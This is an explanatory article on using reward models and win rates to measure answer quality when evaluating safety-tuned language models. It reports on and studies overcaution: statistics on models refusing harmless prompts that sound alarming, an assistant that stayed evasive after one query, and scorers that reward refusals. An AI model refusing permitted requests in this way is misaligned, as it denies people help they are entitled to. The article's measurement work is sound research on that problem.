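# Reward models as measures of response quality in evaluations of safety-tuned language models

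## What a reward model is and why safety studies use one

Language models that follow instructions will follow harmful ones too unless their developers train them otherwise. A study of such training has to measure both how much harm the model still does and how well it still answers. Measuring harm alone is not enough, because a model that refused every prompt would be harmless but useless, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues observe in *XSTest* (2023). *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a milder case from practice, an earlier assistant that often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable query. The crowdworkers whose choices trained it had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs.

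A reward model is one inexpensive way to get the missing measure of quality. It gives a prompt and response a single score, and it is trained so that responses people preferred score higher. Developers build reward models mainly to steer the training of chat models, but anyone can reuse a released one as an evaluator. It then scores answers from both the safety-tuned model and the reference model, which is the same model without the safety tuning. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the safety-tuned model's response scores higher.

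### Safety tuning, refusal and over-refusal

Safety tuning is further training meant to stop a model from following harmful requests. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues took 2,000 questions that hired testers had written to provoke bad behaviour, rewrote them as instructions and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on the mixture. One example asks for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. The reply is a refusal, a response that declines to do what the prompt asks. It apologises, cites the law and offers help with something legal instead.

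Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues call it exaggerated safety, and their test suite contains 250 safe prompts that use alarming words, such as prompts about killing weeds in a garden or stealing a car in a video game. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them. It partially refused another 21.6%, mixing refusal with an answer. For example, it warned against "killing time" at an airport and then listed ways to pass the time. Partial compliance, by contrast, means giving general information on a request but withholding actionable detail.

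These behaviours show up on different kinds of prompt, so evaluators sort test prompts into prompt sets. Each set contains one kind, such as ordinary prompts, harmful prompts, or safe prompts that sound alarming.

### How a reward model learns its score

A reward model is trained on human labels, each a person's recorded judgement of which of two responses is better. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method that most later work follows. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and every pair within a ranking became one training comparison. The researchers then took a language model already tuned on written demonstrations, removed the final layer, which produces words, and trained the rest to output one number.

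People often disagree about such comparisons. The contractors in that project agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five annotators to judge each pair and found only moderate agreement on the raw labels (a weighted kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.878 after they removed outlying labels, pairs with widely scattered judgements and pairs with no clear winner. This filtering leaves the reward model with few close calls to train on, but comparisons between a model and its lightly tuned copy may well include many close calls.

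To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the person chose response W over response L, the loss is

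loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, W) − r(x, L))))].

Suppose two responses to one prompt score 2.5 and 1.5. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of comparisons would favour the first response. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, and a difference of 2 predicts that 88% of comparisons would favour the higher-scoring response.

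Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used held-out comparisons to test whether people choose the higher-scoring response as often as the formula predicts. The predictions closely matched people's choices when the reward models were trained on helpfulness labels alone. Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than predicted. These results hold for responses like those in the training data and may not extend to a safety-tuned model from another laboratory answering other prompts.

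The formula also assumes that one number per response can account for everyone's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways this assumption fails. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also differ in what they value, and pairwise choices alone cannot identify the groups with different values. The score therefore blends the labellers' preferences and applies imperfectly to other people. In the OpenAI project, reward models correctly predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time.

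### Why only differences within a prompt count

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes 2.5 and 1.5 to 12.5 and 11.5, but the difference is still 1, the prediction still 73% and the loss still 0.31, so training doesn't favor either pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows more generally that two reward functions produce identical preference probabilities if they differ by any function of the prompt alone, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x).

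An answer about cooking that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 1. A score of 0 does not mark the line between good and bad either. The OpenAI researchers set the zero by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. Two models can still be compared on the same prompts, because any constant specific to a prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

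In practice, raw scores are less arbitrary than the algebra allows. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the top-scoring 30%. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The subtraction left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average human helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had been trained on pairwise choices, so even their raw scores had carried some information about which prompts had drawn good answers. The training loss does not guarantee that information, and an evaluator cannot tell how much of it a given model's scores carry without human ratings to test against.

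### Classifiers, implicit rewards and cost models

The kind of reward model described so far is a classifier, a language model with an added layer that outputs one number. Some developers train the same architecture on ratings instead of choices, so that it predicts a score such as a helpfulness mark from 0 to 4. A difference of 1 between two responses' scores then means a predicted difference of one mark, not a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response would be chosen.

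An implicit reward comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chat model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The tuned model still defines a score, which is a constant multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it assigns to a response and the probability its starting model assigns to the same response. A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. An evaluator needs both models to compute this score, and the evidence gives little reason to do so. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, found that DPO models generalised poorly to established preference test sets. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace this weakness to a heavier reliance on superficial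 cues in the wording than explicit reward models show. It can appear even when both kinds of model share the same training data and base model.

A cost model is a scoring model trained on judgements of harmfulness instead of general preference, so a higher score means a more harmful answer. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers marked each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The cost model's loss combines a Bradley–Terry term, which trains the model to score the more harmful answer in a pair higher, with a second term that pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, a meaning it doesn't have in a reward model. One drawback, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out, is that the Bradley–Terry term forces one answer to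 score higher even when both are harmless.

*Safe RLHF* illustrates the two criteria with the question of how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is the more helpful response, and a refusal is the more harmless one. A reward model trained on helpfulness labels and a cost model trained on harmlessness labels should therefore rank the two responses in opposite order of merit. Many general-purpose reward models are trained on a mixture of both kinds of label, and the mixture varies between models.

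### The alternatives compared

Human labels remain the standard against which researchers check other methods, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) roughly estimates that evaluating 1,000 items takes several days and costs more than $1,000 with people, but takes hours and costs $10 to $50 with an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to say which of two responses is better. A widely used prompt, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces, asks the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore length and order, and finish by choosing one response or declaring a tie.

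Bianchi and colleagues used all the main methods. Two of the authors compared responses by hand on 50 instructions from each of three prompt sets. To save money, they gave the LLM judge, ChatGPT, only the first 300 prompts of the test. They also used three question-answering benchmarks with fixed answers and an openly released reward model.

| Method | What it measures | Rough cost | Repeatability |
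|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Which response the chosen people prefer | Over $1,000 per 1,000 items | Two people often disagree |
| LLM judge | Which response the judge picks under a written instruction | $10–50 per 1,000 items | Some verdicts change on a rerun; the provider may withdraw the model |
| Multiple-choice benchmark | Knowledge and reasoning, with fixed answers | About a cent per 1,000 items for exact-match scoring | High |
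| Open reward model | Predicted preference of the people who labelled its training data | Computing time, with no fee per item | Nearly exact with the same weights |

Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss over-refusal altogether, although they are inexpensive and repeatable. The LLaMA model of Bianchi and colleagues scored 77.16 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, with no safety examples in its training data and 77.09 with 2,000. Yet the version with 2,000 examples gave over-cautious responses to more than half of the safe prompts from *XSTest*. Safety tuning had changed the model's willingness to answer while leaving its knowledge intact, and a quality measure has to score free-form responses to detect that change.

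LLM judges can read free-form responses, but they don't always give the same verdict when a comparison is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models identical comparisons 50 times each and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. This was a hard test because Yagubyan chose closely matched responses. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the judge always picks its most probable next word, reduces the inconsistency but doesn't eliminate it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges this way on one cloud platform and measured flip rates from 0.13% to nearly 10% across judges. Much of this noise averages out. For Ayyagari's main judge, no model's overall win or loss against the baseline changed across ten reruns. The noise matters most for single items and narrow margins.

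### The appeal of open reward models

An open reward model has fixed weights that anyone can download. It scores a response without generating text, so sampling adds no noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reran three reward models on a different type of processor and at a different numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. Such changes are likely to reverse the ranking of two responses only when their scores are nearly tied.

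A reward model with fixed weights also remains usable when a vendor withdraws or changes its own models. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 has no English results because the provider closed access to it after the Portuguese essays and before the English ones. Several of the vendors' model names are also aliases, which can later point to a different model. Lambert and colleagues left the scores of private providers' reward models out of their paper because nobody could reproduce those scores. An LLM judge with open weights also avoids depending on a vendor, but it usually has to generate a verdict in text, while a reward model needs one pass over each response.

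Because reward models are inexpensive to run, studies can make comparisons that would be impractical with human raters alone. *Safe RLHF* calls human evaluation the gold standard but judges it impractical as the only method, so its researchers trained a reward model and a cost model to compare successive versions of their chat model quickly. Bianchi and colleagues could score six safety-tuned versions of one model against the reference model on several prompt sets, and they published their code so that others could run the same evaluators.

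Repeatability protects only against random error. A reward model with length bias, a tendency to score longer responses higher even when they are no better, will show the same bias on every run. Anthropic's 2022 paper on helpful and harmless assistants describes another kind of error that is directly relevant to refusals. It compares two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a fluent account with mistakes, including the wrong number of electors. The researchers had marked the honest response as better, but their preference models scored the fluent one much higher.

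## Computing and reading a reward-model win rate

To compute a win rate, an evaluator chooses the prompt sets, generates responses from both models under the same settings, and puts each prompt and response into the reward model's own chat template. The evaluator then checks for cut-off text, scores every response, compares the two scores for each prompt, and reports the share of wins for each prompt set. Mistakes in these steps rarely cause an error message, because the scoring program still returns plausible numbers.

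### From prompts to scores

A win rate can mislead if the safety-tuned model saw the test prompts in training, because its responses may look better than they would on new prompts. Bianchi and colleagues therefore kept their 50 ordinary test instructions out of the training data. A win rate can also mislead if a prompt is in the wrong set. A few of the 100 questions in one of their harmful sets are merely negative in tone, such as one asking why the television series *Breaking Bad* is so bad. Refusing to answer that question is over-refusal, but it would count as safe behaviour if the reward model scored the refusal higher.

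Both models need the same system prompt, temperature and length limit. Otherwise the win rate mixes the effect of safety tuning with the effect of the settings. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering it to get steadier results, unless the aim is to study the model at that lower temperature. In one worked example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. Its average score is 67% at normal temperature but 75% at zero, where it always gives its more probable answer.

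The chat template is the set of markers that show a model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Leaving one out can make a reward model's scores much less reliable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far a response's score drops when it is paired with a randomly chosen wrong prompt. For one open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the drop was 3.16 standard deviations with the full template and 0.51 without the marker that ends the response. Without that marker, the drop shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for three of the other four models they tested this way, and by 0.57 for the fourth. A likely reason is that many reward models compute the score at the last token, so without the end marker they compute it at an unfamiliar position. Using the same faulty template for both chat models doesn't cancel the error, because the scores now depend much less on whether a response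 answers its prompt.

A reward model's score also depends on the text around the response. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of ethical scenarios. When the prompt was a fixed yes-or-no question and each scenario was the reply, the models scored the right scenario higher 42–59% of the time, where chance is 50%. With an instruction that matched the task, they did so 69–79% of the time. In a multi-turn conversation, the reward model also needs the earlier turns. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that keeping only the last user message shifted the final response's score by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the scorer.

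Text can be lost when the chat model hits its length limit before finishing, or when the evaluator sends more text than the reward model accepts. In the second case, reward-model software often cuts from the right, which removes the end of the response and can also remove the end marker. One chat model often loses more text than the other. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, 172 of 3,246 responses reached the generation limit, and 142 of those came from one of the two chat models. A wordier model then loses comparisons because its answers stop mid-sentence. Counting the cut responses separately for each model shows the problem, and a higher limit usually fixes it.

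Before scoring new responses, an evaluator can check that a reward model is installed correctly by reproducing a published result. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this on RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues' benchmark, and on its successor. In twelve comparisons, their scores were within one point of the published figures, but the combined output of another model, ArmoRM, scored 4.8 points below the published figure on the newer benchmark. A study should also name which of a model's outputs it used. ArmoRM, for example, produces a helpfulness score as well as the combined one, and a wrong prompt lowered the helpfulness score by 3.6 standard deviations but the combined score by only 2.3.

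The evaluator must compare the models' responses to the same prompt. If one model's response is missing, the evaluator should drop that prompt for both models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five chat models different mixes of prompts and ranked the models by mean score. In 20 such assignments, the ranking differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts between 0 and 12 times, depending on the reward model. One cause is that most of the reward models gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, although people rated those responses about as helpful as the rest.

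### The win rate and the mean difference

For prompt i, write aᵢ for the safety-tuned model's response and bᵢ for the reference model's. The score difference is

dᵢ = r(xᵢ, aᵢ) − r(xᵢ, bᵢ).

The tuned model wins when dᵢ is above zero, loses when it is below, and ties when the scores are equal. With W wins, T ties and L losses,

win rate = (W + T/2) / (W + T + L).

*Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for verdicts from people and from an LLM judge. Because each tie counts as half a win, the two models' rates always add up to 100%. Two identical models score 50% each, and a rate of 46% for one model means 54% for the other.

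Bianchi and colleagues instead describe counting how often the tuned model's score is higher, which treats a tie as a loss. This makes little difference when ties are rare, but a lightly tuned model sometimes repeats its starting model's response word for word. In one of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's training experiments, 2–7% of responses were identical to the starting model's. On 100 prompts with 47 wins, 47 losses and 6 identical responses, counting only wins gives 47%, while the formula above gives 50%. Rounding can also create ties, because bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in this work, represents values between 8 and 16 only in steps of 0.0625.

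A win rate shows how often the tuned model scores higher, but not by how much. Suppose a tuned model gains 0.1 on eight prompts and loses 2.0 on two. Its win rate is 80%, but its mean score changes by (8 × 0.1 − 2 × 2.0) / 10 = −0.32. Judged by the win rate alone, safety tuning improved the model, although it may have made two answers much worse and barely changed the rest. A third summary uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each score difference into the predicted share of people's choices that would favour the tuned response. That share is 52.5% for a gain of 0.1 and 11.9% for a loss of 2.0, so the average over the ten prompts is 44%.

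The mean difference can also mislead, because equal gaps in score need not mean equal changes in quality. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on helpfulness choices, and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt. A gap of 2.0 might separate the best response from the worst on one prompt, but two middling responses on another. A few prompts with widely spread scores can also dominate the mean. Reward models differ in the scale and shape of their score distributions, as Lambert and colleagues found, so a change of −0.32 on one model can't be compared with a change on another.

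Once the scores exist, reporting both summaries with a histogram of the differences requires no further scoring. An evaluator can also treat small gaps as ties. If differences below 0.2 count as ties, the ten-prompt example has no wins, eight ties and two losses, for a win rate of 40% with each tie counted as half a win. The evaluator has to fix the threshold before anyone sees the results, because raising it from 0 to 0.2 halves the win rate in this example.

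No summary of the score differences can show whether both responses were good or both were bad. Two excellent answers may differ by 0.1, and so may two useless ones. When Bianchi and colleagues compared responses by hand, they could choose "both good" or "both poor" as well as a winner. People often judge two responses to be equally good. In HelpSteer2, a public set of human preferences, 22% of the training pairs (1,911 of 8,677) were ties. A reward model will nearly always score one response in such a pair higher, and the win rate counts this the same as a clear win.

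### Sampling error

Suppose the tuned model wins on 23 of 50 ordinary prompts and loses on 27. The win rate is 46%, which looks like a slight loss of quality. For an observed rate p on n prompts, the Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 33% to 60%. The result fits a model that people would find clearly worse, and it also fits one that is somewhat better.

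The familiar interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer in this case but fails near 0% and 100%, where win rates on harmful prompts often lie. For 50 wins out of 50, it has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true rates and found that, with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson formula assumes that every prompt is a win or a loss, so a study that gives half credit for ties should use a bootstrap, which recomputes the rate on many random resamples of the prompts.

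Planning works the same way in reverse. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that an evaluation needs. A win-or-loss result near 50% has a variance of about 0.25, so telling 46% from 50% with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.04² ≈ 1,200 prompts.

| Prompts | Wins | 95% Wilson interval | Departure from 50% detectable with 80% power |
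|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 33–60% | 20 points |
| 100 | 46 | 37–56% | 14 points |
| 200 | 92 | 39–53% | 10 points |
| 500 | 230 | 42–50% | 6 points |
| 1,200 | 552 | 43–49% | 4 points |

Repeated sampling can partly replace new prompts. Each model answers every prompt several times, and the evaluator averages the results for each prompt before averaging across prompts. The benefit depends on how much of the noise comes from the sampled answers. If the tuned model's chance of winning ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, Miller's calculation implies that four independent pairs of responses per prompt halve the variance. About 610 prompts would then give the same precision as 1,200 with one pair each, but no amount of resampling would reduce the number of prompts needed below about 410. Resampling helps more when the two models are so alike that each has a nearly even chance of winning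 on every prompt.

Four response pairs on the same prompt are not independent, so they don't count as four prompts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, handles this by resampling whole prompts with all their responses. Prompts written from a common pattern also need to be resampled together. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

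A win rate is a paired measure because both models answer the same prompt. The mean difference also needs a paired standard error, calculated from the individual dᵢ. On HelpSteer2 prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that differences between prompts accounted for 34–64% of the variation in six reward models' scores. Subtracting within each prompt removes that variation. Chandrahas's library includes a paired permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as extreme as the observed one. In the ten-prompt example, half of all sign patterns produce such a mean, so the fall of 0.32 is weak evidence. Eight wins out of ten are not much stronger evidence, with a two-sided p-value of 0.11.

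Studies often compare several safety-tuned versions with one reference model. Suppose version A beats the reference on 23 of 50 prompts and version B on 28. McNemar's test uses only the prompts where the two versions had different results. If only A won on 4 prompts and only B won on 9, the exact p-value is 0.27, so B's lead could easily be chance. Testing six versions on four prompt sets makes 24 comparisons with the reference. If none of the versions really differed from it and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 71%. Chandrahas corrected for multiple comparisons when reanalysing a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant.

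Comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists, is an inexpensive check on the whole procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison. In a reward-model evaluation, the reference model would answer every prompt twice with different random seeds, and the win rate of one batch over the other should be close to 50%. A win rate clearly above or below 50% points to a fault, such as different templates or length limits for the two batches.

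That paper also uses equivalence tests, which suit safety studies because these usually claim that quality has not fallen. An interval of 33% to 60% can't support that claim, even though it includes 50%. The evaluator should decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable, for example a win rate no lower than 45%, and then require the whole interval to lie above that threshold. If the true rate is 50%, about 780 prompts give an 80% chance of passing.

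### Why each prompt set needs its own win rate

On a harmful prompt, the reference model often complies and the safety-tuned model refuses. Which response wins then depends mostly on whether the reward model scores refusals higher, and much less on how well either response is written. Lambert and colleagues paired refusals with harmful answers to dangerous requests. ArmoRM scored the refusal higher in 93% of pairs, and another open reward model, UltraRM-13b, did so in 18%. Suppose a tuned model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts that the reference model answers, and each model wins half of the other ten comparisons. If those percentages held here, the win rate for the same responses would be 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.05 = 89% with ArmoRM and 0.90 × 0.18 + 0.05 = 21% with UltraRM-13b. A high win rate on harmful prompts therefore means that the tuned model refuses and that the reward model scores refusals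 higher. A direct count of refusals or a cost model is a better measure of safety.

On ordinary prompts both models usually answer, so the scores compare one answer with another. On these prompts a win rate can measure how well the safety-tuned model has kept its response quality, provided the rate is adjusted for length and corrected with human labels. An occasional refusal of an ordinary request will normally count as a loss, as it should.

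Safe prompts with alarming wording need a third figure, because refusing them is a mistake, and a reward model that favours refusals everywhere will reward it. Lambert and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-14B-Chat as an implicit reward model. It preferred refusals to dangerous answers in 93% of pairs, but preferred the proper answer to a safe prompt with alarming wording in only 42%. High win rates from this model on harmful prompts would not be evidence that it judges responses to harmless ones well.

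Pooling the sets produces an average weighted by the number of prompts in each. If a tuned model wins on 40% of ordinary prompts and 90% of harmful ones, its pooled rate is 65% with 100 prompts of each kind, but 45% with 180 ordinary prompts and 20 harmful ones. The same two models therefore show a clear gain on the first mix and a loss on the second. Test collections built for safety work tend to contain more harmful prompts than harmless ones. Four of Bianchi and colleagues' sets together contain 50 ordinary instructions, 50 safe but alarming prompts, 100 malicious instructions and 178 prompts for hateful text. A model that won on 40% of the harmless prompts and 90% of the harmful ones would have a pooled rate of 77% on that collection.

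Bowyer and colleagues give a statistical reason for keeping such groups apart. Results from different sub-tasks don't come from one common distribution, so a large combined sample can't justify a narrow error bar. If a decision requires a single figure, the evaluator can weight each group's rate by its expected share of prompts in real use and publish the weights with the result. For a service where 2% of requests are harmful, the model in the example would score 0.98 × 40% + 0.02 × 90% = 41%.

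## How safety-tuning studies have used the measure

Bianchi and colleagues applied several methods to the same models, so their study can be used to see where a reward-model win rate agrees with other evidence and what it misses. Many later studies score helpfulness and harm separately, and some of the newest also count refusals.

### The safety-tuned LLaMA study

The main experiment used LLaMA 7B. The reference model was trained only on 20,000 instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public general-purpose collection. Six safety-tuned versions were trained on the same data plus up to 2,000 safety examples, which made up 9% of the largest mixture.

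Bianchi and colleagues measured quality with the reward model that the OpenAssistant project had used to train its open chat model. The reward model is a version of DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model from Microsoft. On the safety sets, the tuned models' responses scored higher than the reference model's more than half the time. On the 50 ordinary prompts, they scored higher slightly less than half the time, and the researchers describe those rates as close to random choice.

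The wins on the safety sets are easy to overinterpret. The researchers checked the reference model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions by hand and found 44 unsafe, so the win rate on that set mainly reflects how this reward model scores refusals. The result on ordinary prompts is more direct evidence about quality, but with only 50 prompts, the slight drop could be due to chance or could understate a real loss.

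The LLM judge's results showed no loss either. The judge, ChatGPT, compared each model's answers to 300 prompts from AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction-following, with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won and its accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

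| Safety examples added | Wins over text-davinci-003 | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.17% | 34.8 | 79.65 |
| 100 | 31.17% | 34.2 | 79.65 |
| 300 | 31.83% | 34.6 | 79.71 |
| 500 | 34.17% | 34.8 | 79.54 |
| 1,000 | 30.83% | 35.2 | 79.33 |
| 1,500 | 33.50% | 34.6 | 79.76 |
| 2,000 | 33.00% | 34.6 | 79.33 |

The model with 2,000 safety examples did 2.8 points better than the reference model. However, a rate near 30% on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and all seven rates lie within two standard deviations of one another. The comparison is also indirect, because the judge never saw a tuned and an untuned answer side by side.

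Two of the researchers directly compared responses from the reference model with those from the versions trained on 500 and 2,000 safety examples, using 50 prompts each from AlpacaEval, the malicious instructions and *XSTest*. They hid the models' names and shuffled the order of the responses. They found no big drop in quality on the AlpacaEval prompts, and found the tuned models safer on the malicious instructions. On *XSTest*, they often preferred the reference model because the tuned models tended to refuse. Hiding the names only partly blinded this comparison, since a refusal usually reveals which model wrote it.

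The *XSTest* prompts came from an early version of the suite, which had ten prompts for each of five types. One type uses words with two meanings, such as "shoot" in "shoot a photo", and another asks about discrimination against absurd groups, such as black olives. Training with 2,000 safety examples led to refusals of more than half of these prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect this happened partly because the training data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

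The study discusses reward-model results for the safety sets and the ordinary prompts, but none for *XSTest*. It therefore doesn't establish whether the OpenAssistant reward model would have penalised the refusals that the annotators disliked. The reward model's win rates alone show large gains on harmful prompts and a negligible loss on ordinary ones, but they don't show the refusals of safe prompts that sound alarming.

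### A harm scorer that marked down helpful answers

To measure safety, Bianchi and colleagues trained a "harmfulness reward model" to predict human ratings of harm. The ratings came from hired testers who had tried to provoke harmful replies in conversation and then scored the result from 0 (no harm) to 4. The model worked as intended on the harmful prompts, where average harm fell with as few as 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. OpenAI's content moderation service, used as a second scorer, showed the same trend.

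The cost model wrongly rated answers to harmless prompts as harmful, both for ordinary instructions and for safe instructions about physical safety, such as explaining why riding a bike reduces pollution. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contained only attempts to provoke harm. A scorer with this fault would score a refusal higher than a useful answer on any prompt, so an increase in over-refusal would look like an improvement.

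Retraining the cost model with 2,000 added helpful examples from OpenAssistant's data, all labelled 0, fixed this fault. Answers on both harmless sets then received low harm scores, and the downward trend on harmful prompts remained. Scoring a few dozen good answers to harmless prompts is an easy way to catch the same fault in any cost model before using it.

Interpreting a harm score also requires reading the responses. MPT-7b-chat, an open chat model from MosaicML, scored 1.65 on the malicious instructions, while the LLaMA version with 500 safety examples scored 1.22. When the researchers read MPT's responses, they often found it asking the user to rephrase the question instead of refusing, which the scores alone would not show.

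The wording of the test prompts also mattered. When the researchers turned instructions into opinion questions by adding "Do you think that" at the start, even the untuned model gave safe replies. It might disagree with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but write an argument for the same claim when told to. A set of harmful prompts phrased as opinion questions would have missed much of the harm that safety tuning removed.

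### Llama 2 and the amount of safety data

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, ran a similar experiment at a much larger scale. They trained six variants of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They averaged scores rather than counting wins. One reward model scored answers to a helpfulness test set, and a second, trained on people's choices of the safest response, scored answers to a safety test set. A higher score from the second model means a safer answer, unlike a cost model, where a higher score means a less safe one.

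As Touvron and colleagues added safety data, the average safety score rose substantially, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. They suggest that helpfulness held steady because the model already had enough helpfulness data. They also looked at the spread of the safety scores, because most of the risk comes from a small number of very bad answers, and found that the lowest scores gradually disappeared. A win rate can miss that change, since it counts replacing a dangerous answer the same as slightly improving a safe one.

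When the researchers used the model, however, they noticed that versions with more safety training answered some questions more cautiously. They trained a classifier to detect refusals and ran it on the model's responses to two sets of prompts. The model trained on all the safety data wrongly refused about 0.05% of prompts in the helpfulness test set. It wrongly refused much more often on a set of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. On both sets, the rate of wrong refusals rose with the amount of safety data.

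Average helpfulness can stay flat even when over-refusal increases. If each wrong refusal lowered a response's score by 5 points, refusing one prompt in 2,000 would lower the average by only 0.0025. The average shows that refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, but it contains almost no information about borderline ones. The full amount of safety data made up about a tenth of the training data, close to the 9% in the largest LLaMA mixture. In both studies, quality measures on ordinary prompts barely changed, while over-refusal of alarming but safe prompts increased.

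Touvron and colleagues also compared two intermediate versions of the chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning and one without. They plotted each prompt's score under one version against its score under the other. Points below the diagonal mark answers that got worse, and the helpfulness plot had no cluster there. Such a plot needs no extra scoring and can reveal a small group of worse answers that an average or a win rate would hide. However, the scores came from Meta's own reward models, which had also guided the chat model's training.

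### Separate scores for help and harm

The Peking University study *Safe RLHF* started with Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model tuned on the Alpaca instructions, and ran three rounds of safety training to produce three chat models called Beaver. It then scored all four models' answers to the same prompts with one reward model for helpfulness and one cost model for harm, and plotted the two scores against each other.

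The answers were initially split almost evenly around zero cost, the boundary between safe and unsafe. The first round shifted them towards lower cost, and the second further reduced the share of harmful answers. The third mostly raised the reward while keeping most answers harmless. A single preference score would not distinguish these stages, because it can rise when answers become either more helpful or less harmful.

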